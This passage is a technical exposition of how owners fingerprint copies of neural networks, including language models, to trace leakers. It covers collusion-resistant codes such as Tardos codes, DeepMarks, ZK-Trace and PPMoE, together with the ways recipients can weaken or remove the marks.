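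Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that a thief who knows the method can remove the mark. The owner would still recognise the model as an unauthorised copy, but would not know who leaked it. Combining several methods helps only against a thief who overlooks one. If the thief reorders everything but does not rotate the query and key weights, the 32 bytes stored there remain, which is enough to identify the recipient.

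An owner who keeps the original could therefore trace a leaker who only fine-tunes, prunes or quantises the model, but not one who also spends a minute running a program that reorders the neurons. To have a chance of tracing that leaker, the owner would need another mark in the values of the weights, which can be recovered by aligning the leaked model's neurons with the original's. The two marks do not interfere, because the owner can write the values first and reorder the neurons afterwards.

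## A different mark in every copy, and recipients who combine their copies

When every copy has a different mark, recipients can compare their copies to find where they differ and use the differences to weaken the marks. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023) point out in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* that one person can do this alone by posing as several clients and collecting several copies.

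### Three recipients and four weights

Suppose an owner marks four weights by moving each up or down by 0.004. Alice's pattern is + + − −, Bob's is + − + − and Carol's is + − − +.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.0310 | −0.0120 | 0.0450 | 0.0080 |
| Alice's copy | 0.0350 | −0.0080 | 0.0410 | 0.0040 |
| Bob's copy | 0.0350 | −0.0160 | 0.0490 | 0.0040 |
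| Carol's copy | 0.0350 | −0.0160 | 0.0410 | 0.0120 |
| Average of the three | 0.0350 | −0.0133 | 0.0437 | 0.0067 |

To read a copy, the owner subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights, multiplies each difference by the matching number in a recipient's pattern, and adds up the products. Alice's copy gives 0.016 for her own pattern and zero for the other two. The average of the three copies gives 0.0053 for each pattern, a third as much.

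Averaging c copies divides each recipient's signal by c. The original weights are the same in every copy, so the noise they cause for a blind reader does not shrink. Because that noise grows with the square root of the number of carriers, the owner needs c² times as many carriers to be equally certain. The 3,600 carriers that stored one bit in an earlier example become 90,000 if five recipients average their copies.

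Colluders can do better than averaging. Alice, Bob and Carol can't tell that weight 1 carries a mark, because all three copies have the same value there. At each of the other three weights, one copy differs from the other two. If they keep weight 1 and take the differing value at the others, they get 0.0350, −0.0080, 0.0490 and 0.0120. Every weight is now 0.004 above the original, and checking for any of the three patterns gives exactly zero.

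The same trick works on strings of random bits. If three recipients with 128-bit strings choose the bit that only one of them has wherever their strings differ, the result matches each of their strings in about 64 places, as it would an innocent person's. Averaging copies also helps recipients avoid accusation. When two do it, each matches the result in about 96 bits, which is the accusation threshold used earlier. When five do it, each matches about 88 bits and reaches 96 only about 8% of the time.

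### DeepMarks

*DeepMarks* (Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar, 2018) uses marks that identify a group of colluders from the average of their copies. Each mark carries a string of bits taken from a block design, an arrangement in which every pair of positions appears together in exactly one block. A small design has seven positions and seven blocks of three. Each recipient's string has zeros at the positions in one block and ones everywhere else.

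| Recipient | Positions of the zeros | String |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0001111 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 | 0110011 |
| C | 1, 6, 7 | 0111100 |
| D | 2, 4, 6 | 1010101 |
| E | 2, 5, 7 | 1011010 |
| F | 3, 4, 7 | 1100110 |
| G | 3, 5, 6 | 1101001 |

To write a string, the owner turns each 1 into +1 and each 0 into −1, multiplies each by its own fixed vector, and adds the results to get a list of target numbers. The owner then averages the layer's filters, as in Uchida's scheme, and trains the network until secret sums of the averages match the targets. The extra training term is the mean squared error between the sums and the targets, so it pulls the sums toward exact values instead of pushing them ever further from zero. All copies should therefore have about the same signal strength, and merging them should give predictable signal levels.

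After averaging, a position stays at +1 only if all the colluders have a 1 there. The owner counts anything lower as 0. If A and B collude, the owner reads 0000011, which no other pair and no single recipient would produce.

This small code fails with three colluders. Any three of A, B, D and G produce 0000001, so the owner can't tell which of the four is innocent. The averages still contain the answer. For example, if A and B colluded with D, only one of the three copies has a 1 at position 2, but if they colluded with G, two of them do. The owner loses this information by rounding every mixed position to 0.

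A design with v positions and blocks of k positions handles up to k − 1 colluders and serves v(v − 1)/(k(k − 1)) recipients. For 10,000 recipients and five colluders, the owner would need about 550 positions, if a suitable design exists. The owner would need 10,000 directions with plain orthogonal patterns.

Chen and colleagues reported that their marks withstood averaging, fine-tuning and pruning in image networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, the code tolerates few reading errors. In the small example, misreading position 6 turns the pattern for A and B into the pattern for A, B, D and G. In *ZK-Trace*, Karim, Raichur and colleagues (2026) tried a code of this kind in networks where many bits were misread. Using it, they accused an innocent recipient in 50% of their collusion trials, and in 58% of the trials where the number of colluders was within the code's design limit.

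### How a Tardos code works

In 2003 the Hungarian mathematician Gábor Tardos published a code that works whatever strategy the colluders choose. It relies on the marking assumption, which says that colluders can alter the message only at positions where their copies differ. The owner proceeds in four steps:

1. For each position, draw a secret bias p between 0 and 1. Values near the ends are the most likely, with a density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)).
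2. Give each recipient a 1 at that position with probability p, and a 0 otherwise.
3. Read the leaked bits and calculate a suspicion score for every recipient.
4. Accuse everyone whose score exceeds a threshold Z.

In the symmetric version that Karim and colleagues use, a recipient with bit x gets the following points at a position where the leaked bit is y:

U = (2y − 1)(x − p) / √(p(1 − p)).

Suppose p is 0.1, so about one recipient in ten has a 1. If the leaked bit is 1, recipients with a 1 get 3 points and the others lose a third of a point. An innocent recipient's expected score is therefore 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0, and the variance is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1. The mean and variance are the same for any p and either leaked bit, so after m positions an innocent recipient's score has mean zero and standard deviation √m.

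Because of the biases, choosing the odd bit doesn't help colluders on average. At about 41% of positions, p is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and if they choose a rare bit there, whoever contributed it gains many points. Choosing the odd bit works better for them where p is close to one half, but they don't know the biases. Whatever they choose, their combined score grows by an average of about 2/π, or 0.64 points, per position. The average score of c colluders over m positions is therefore about 2m/(πc), so at least one of them scores that much or more.

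If innocent scores followed a bell curve, the threshold

Z = √(2m ln(N/ε))

would keep the chance of accusing any of N innocent recipients below ε. Setting the colluders' average score equal to Z gives the necessary length:

m = (π²/2) c² ln(N/ε).

This is only a planning estimate. A colluder whose expected score just reaches the threshold escapes about half the time. A rare bit can also add so many points at once that innocent recipients get high scores more often than a bell curve predicts.

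### Between 460 and 60,000 bits

Published lengths for Tardos codes differ widely, partly because the papers address different questions. The table compares them for five colluders, 10,000 recipients and a risk of one in a million. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.

| Basis | Formula | Length in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tardos's proof, risk to one innocent recipient | 100c² ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉ | 35,000 |
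| Tardos's proof, risk that any recipient is wrongly accused | 100c² ⌈ln(N/ε)⌉ | 60,000 |
| Later proof by Laarhoven and de Weger | 23.79c² ln(N/ε) | 13,700 |
| Planning estimate | (π²/2)c² ln(N/ε) | 2,840 |
| Theoretical limit for large groups | 2c² ln N | 460 |

The figures of 35,000 and 460 are therefore not directly comparable. With the 35,000-bit code, each innocent person has a one-in-a-million chance of being accused, which adds up to a chance of up to 1% that someone among 10,000 people is wrongly accused. The 460-bit limit is the length at which errors could in principle disappear as the number of recipients grows, so it doesn't set a particular error rate. It also assumes many colluders, which makes it only a rough guide for five. Replacing N with N/ε in that formula would give about 1,150 bits.

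A language model has room for any of these codes. Even 60,000 bits with 3,600 carriers each would take up 216 million weights, or 3% of a seven-billion-weight model. If colluders could only average their copies, the owner would not need a code. Each recipient could have a separate random pattern of shifts on the same 880,000 weights, with each shift one-twentieth of a typical weight. These patterns would be enough to identify one of five colluders among 10,000 recipients at the same risk. But three colluders could erase them by choosing the odd value at each weight, as Alice, Bob and Carol did.

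### When merged networks break the assumption

The marking assumption fits a message made of separate bits that nobody can change without seeing them. But recipients of a model can fine-tune or add noise to every weight, including weights that are identical across their copies. Merging the copies can also produce a network that behaves in ways none of them did.

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González taught each copy of a small digit-recognition network its own labels for 1,000 secret images. The labels formed a Tardos code with ten symbols, one for each digit. A merged network sometimes gave a label that none of the colluders' copies had learned, but they found that enough of the other labels survived for tracing to work.

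A follow-up, *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2024), moved the scheme to federated learning, in which many parties train a model together without sharing their data. A central server combined the updates of 100 parties and sent each party its own marked copy. When two parties averaged their copies, the server could identify neither of them from the labels in 497 of 500 trials. Very few neurons had memorised the labels, probably too few for the labels to survive merging. Switching off a random 20% of signals during training forced the network to use more neurons, and the server then identified at least one colluder every time. With six colluders who also pruned the merged network, the server needed 97 secret images on average.

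The same copies also had marks in their weights, which did much better. The server projected a layer of 73,728 weights onto 1,000 secret directions and assigned each party a pattern at right angles to all the others. To read a party's signal, it divided the sum for that party's pattern by the length of the projected vector. Averaging c copies cuts each signal to 1/c of its original size, but it also shortens the vector to 1/√c of its original length, so the reading falls only to 1/√c of its original value, or 0.41 for six colluders.

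With a threshold of 0.11, the server identified all six colluders in all 500 trials, even after they had pruned 80% of the neurons. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González chose this threshold to avoid accusing innocent parties in their trials, but it would be too low for testing unrelated networks. A random list of 1,000 numbers gives readings with a standard deviation of about 0.032, so each party's reading would exceed 0.11 about once in 4,000 tests. With 100 parties, the server would wrongly accuse at least one of them in about 2.5% of tests on unrelated networks.

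### A Tardos code in the weights

Karim and colleagues put a Tardos code directly into the weights. In their experiments, ten simulated monitoring stations train a network to recognise interference with satellite navigation. The network multiplies its internal signals by 4,800 scale factors, which carry the code. Before sending each station its copy, the server fine-tunes that copy until the signs of 512 sums of these factors encode the station's string. The multipliers are public, but the biases and the other stations' strings are secret.

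This code is meant for two colluders. With ten stations and a risk of one in a thousand, the threshold Z is about 97. Two colluders would score about 163 each if every bit were read correctly, and about 120 with the error rates that Karim and colleagues measured. Three would score about 80 each on average. This agrees well with their trials, in which a threshold of 97 caught at least one of three colluders 65% of the time with satellite data and 50% with CIFAR-10.

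They then tested all single copies and all pairs from 16 sets of ten stations. They identified the right station for all 160 single copies and at least one colluder in 712 of 720 averaged pairs, without accusing an innocent station. Before each accusation, a program calculated an upper limit on the chance that an innocent station's string would score so highly against the bits actually read. This calculation allows the errors to be dependent on one another, but it requires that the innocent stations' strings had no influence on the leaked model.

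These tests also measured how often averaged weights violate the marking assumption. At positions where both colluders had the same bit, the server read the opposite bit 11.2% of the time with satellite data and 14.0% with CIFAR-10. Single copies had similar error rates, 12% and 15%, so averaging probably didn't cause the errors. The server had apparently failed to write some of the bits. By the usual formula, an error rate q multiplies the necessary code length by 1/(1 − 2q)², so a 12% error rate requires a code about 73% longer.

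The mark lowered the accuracy of each copy by about 4.5 percentage points. A thief who trained a new network to imitate a copy erased the mark completely. A station can also estimate its own string from its copy and train the network towards the opposite bits. In a test with 20 copies, this brought every score below the threshold. Training for twice as long pushed the scores so far below zero that the server could recognise the tampering, but an attacker who stopped in time would escape detection. Karim and colleagues have no remedy for this attack.

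### Ready-made adapters for each licensee

The server in that scheme has to fine-tune every copy. Liu and colleagues avoid this in PPMoE, their scheme for mixture-of-experts language models. The owner trains a bank of 64 adapters once, four for each of 16 positions. For each licensee, the owner picks one adapter at every position and adds all 16 to the weights of the attention blocks:

W′ = W + U₁ + U₂ + … + U₁₆.

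This allows 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, different copies. For OLMoE, a model with 6.9 billion weights, training the bank took 1.3 hours on one A100 processor, and assembling a copy took 0.6 seconds on a desktop computer.

To read the mark from a leaked file, the owner subtracts the original weights W and works out which adapters best explain what is left. Let R be the remainder. The owner looks for the 64 coefficients β that minimise

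‖R − (β₁U₁ + β₂U₂ + … + β₆₄U₆₄)‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences over all the weights. This is ordinary linear regression, with one equation for every weight and only 64 unknowns. In unaltered copies, the coefficients were above 0.9998 for the adapters that the owner had added and about 0.0001 for the others. The owner counts anything above 0.5 as present. If a thief has reordered or rescaled the weights, the owner first aligns them with the original.

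The mark can be read even after heavy rounding of the weights. Liu and colleagues tested three rounding methods. With two of them, they still read every symbol at 2 bits per weight, by which point the models were useless. With the third, they read at least 95% of the symbols at 3 bits but lost most of the mark at 2. The owner can also send secret prompts to a suspect service and compare its answers with those of candidate copies. This method recovered 234 of 240 marks in full from text alone.

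When licensees average their copies, the regression also gives each adapter's share at each position. For example, if three licensees average their copies, and at the first position two have adapter 2 and one has adapter 0, the coefficients are 0.67 for adapter 2 and 0.33 for adapter 0. The owner then searches for three licensees whose adapters fit the proportions at all 16 positions. Averaging alone cannot remove the mark, because every copy has exactly one adapter per position, so the coefficients at a position add up to 1 in any weighted average.

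The next table gives the size of the largest groups of colluders in which Liu and colleagues identified every member in every trial. The figure in brackets is the size of the largest group in which they always identified at least one member.

| Adapters per position | Positions | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 8 | 5 (8) | 2 (3) | 0 (0) |
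| 4 | 16 | 20 (30) | 8 (8) | 5 (5) |
| 4 | 32 | 64 (100) | 16 (20) | 8 (8) |
| 16 | 12 | 64 (100) | 50 (64) | 20 (20) |

The method is limited because different groups of licensees can produce the same average. At each position, two licensees' choices among four adapters can combine in ten ways, so eight positions allow 10⁸ (100 million) patterns. But 10,000 licensees form about 50 million pairs, so a pattern will often fit more than one pair, and the owner then accuses nobody. With 16 positions there are 10¹⁶ patterns, and pairs rarely share one.

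PPMoE needs only sixteen positions, far fewer than a Tardos code would need for five colluders among 10,000 recipients, because the owner reads exact proportions instead of single bits. But Liu and colleagues tested only plain averaging. Colluders could instead take some layers from one copy and others from another, and the owner would then have to run the regression on each layer separately.

The marked models kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on average, but one model's coding score fell from 55.8% to 49.9%, and another's reading score fell from 45.7% to 38.3%. The scheme also requires the original model to stay private. All five models in the experiments are openly available, so a thief could remove their marks by copying the attention weights from the public release.

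### Making merged copies useless

A short mark has too few bits for a tracing code, which identifies recipients who combine their copies. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives each copy of an image generator a 48-bit fingerprint, which is read from the pictures the copy produces. The method prevents merged copies from working properly, rather than trying to identify the colluders.

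One method adds a small module to the generator, with 128 channels between two layers of weights. For each user, it reorders the channels, rescales them and reverses some of their signs in ways that leave the output the same. But averaging two users' copies mixes unrelated channels. When two users merged their copies of Stable Diffusion 2, the FID, a measure of image quality for which lower is better, rose from 23 to 79.

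Colluders could try to put the channels back in the same order before averaging, which may not be hard. The fingerprint sets only the factors and constants between the two layers, so the first layer's filters differ between copies only in order, size and sign. Colluders could match them by the proportions of their weights, as an owner does when realigning neurons.

### Innocent recipients, and the owner's own copy

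Colluders who know another recipient's string can frame that person by writing it into their own copy. A Tardos code protects innocent people only while their strings and the biases stay secret. ZK-Trace also contains public marks identifying the stations that helped train the model. When Karim and colleagues copied a victim's public mark into another model, the mark matched perfectly, but the secret string did not implicate the victim in any of ten tests.

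Even a correct reading identifies only the recipient of a copy. Someone may have stolen the file from that recipient, or an employee may have leaked it without permission.

A leaked copy may also have come from the model's owner. The server in ZK-Trace holds every copy it sends out, and Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme cannot distinguish a leak by the server from a leak by the recipient. The server registers each string in advance under a commitment, but it could still write a registered string into a new copy and leak that. In PPMoE, anyone with access to the original model, the adapter bank and the list of licensees could produce any licensee's copy in seconds.

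A signed receipt would prove that a recipient received a particular copy, but not that nobody else had it. For images and music, cryptographers have designed a stronger protection called asymmetric fingerprinting, in which the seller and the buyer create the marked copy together and only the buyer sees the result. If that copy leaks, the seller cannot have been the source. For a language model, the seller and the buyer would have to run such a protocol over at least the marked weights, and the seller could no longer check the finished copy before the buyer received it.
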